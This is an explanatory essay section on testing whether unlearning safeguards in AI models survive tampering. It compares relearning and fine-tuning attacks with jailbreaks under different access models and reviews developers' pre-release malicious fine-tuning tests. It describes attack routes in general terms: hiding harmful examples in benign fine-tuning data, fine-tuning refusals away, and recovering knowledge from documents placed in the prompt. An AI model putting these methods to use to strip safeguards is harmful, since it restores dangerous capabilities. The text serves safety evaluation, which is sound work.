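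Developers' own tests seem especially likely to use attacks that are too weak. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that papers introducing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best result Casper and colleagues knew of was resistance to several hundred steps. The gap is hard to measure precisely because examples and steps are different units. But a short relearning run with untuned settings can't give a cautious upper estimate of how much unlearned knowledge an attacker could recover, because a better-tuned run, or even a good jailbreak, might recover more.

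### Which attacker the test is for

If users can only send prompts, the evaluator should test jailbreaks directly. They can add a relearning test as a precaution, in case someone finds a new jailbreak or steals the weights.

A fine-tuning interface lets customers train the model on uploaded data while the provider keeps the weights. Thinking Machines, which runs such a service, places the risk between that of prompt-only access and released weights. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out that the provider can still monitor use and withdraw access. A test for this setting should follow the service's rules on data and training length. Harmless-looking data matters most here, because a provider's filters may block papers on the forgotten topic but will accept arithmetic problems. Attackers can also hide a small share of harmful examples in ordinary data. The two existing results for RMU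 after arithmetic training contradict each other, so a provider would have to test its own model.

Once the weights are public, a jailbreak test can't replace a relearning test. Users can retrain the model as they like, switch off any filters around it and share the altered copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but highly motivated attackers are a concern. The UK AI Security Institute recommends audits with full access to open-weight models, since tests of inputs and outputs can't show what a modified model would do.

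Cost offers little protection against such an attacker, since Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also describe a threat that neither test covers. In earlier work, a model that knew little about biological threats could still answer questions about them when its prompt included a textbook or paper.

### The case for testing beyond the expected attack

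Che and colleagues defend tampering tests for closed models with a principle from safety engineering. Builders design a structure to carry several times its expected load, partly because they can't foresee every load. Evaluators can't foresee every prompt either, and a better search may find a jailbreak that an earlier one missed. A model that withstands fine-tuning has some margin against jailbreaks that nobody has tried.

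The comparison with buildings is imperfect because an engineer tests a floor with more of the same weight it will carry in use, whereas fine-tuning is a different kind of stress from prompting. The size of the safety margin is therefore unknown, and the argument depends on fine-tuning continuing to recover at least as much as new jailbreaks do.

A developer of closed models could also reply that the margin is too strict. At the 0.40 limit, it would mean rejecting RR, which resisted every jailbreak and still produced good text. For a model that users can only prompt, failing the tampering test seems a better reason to search harder for jailbreaks than to reject the method. Rejection makes more sense if the developer has no other safeguards or expects to release the weights later.

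Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, gives the test more weight, arguing that resistance to brief fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a closed model. For an open-weight model, he thinks it would support only the claim that the model is probably no worse than existing alternatives. The difference makes sense because brief fine-tuning goes beyond what a user of a closed model can do, but an attacker with the weights can keep training.

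One compromise is to set different limits for closed and open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that closed models can tolerate higher risk thresholds because restricted access reduces some of the risk, while developers of open-weight models need to be more conservative. For unlearning, that would mean allowing closed models a higher score after tampering. With Che and colleagues' models, the compromise helps only if the limit is very loose. RR would pass only if the limit were at least 0.66, which is close to the original model's score of 0.70.

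### What developers report before releasing weights

Some developers now report fine-tuning tests before an open release, but this is still uncommon. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's published safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no tampering attacks. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of such tests before release for only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

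OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment of released weights should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them. To test such modifications, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), trained one version of gpt-oss on biology tasks with access to a web browser and another on hacking challenges, trying to make each as capable as possible. Both fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in those fields. The biology version may have been slightly more capable than other open models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

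Thinking Machines ran a similar check in 2026 on two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking tasks. It reports that the fine-tuned versions remained comparable to existing open models, but its announcement gives no scores. This test was narrower than OpenAI's because it removed refusals but did not try to maximize the models' capabilities in those fields.

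*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that estimating the worst case for an open-weight model requires malicious fine-tuning, but adds that nobody yet knows how to do this rigorously. The gpt-oss and Inkling tests were designed to measure what a model could do after an attacker had trained it, regardless of whether it recovered old knowledge or learned something new, and not to show whether unlearning had worked. A developer deciding whether to release weights has to count both recovered and new knowledge, although researchers studying unlearning have to separate them.
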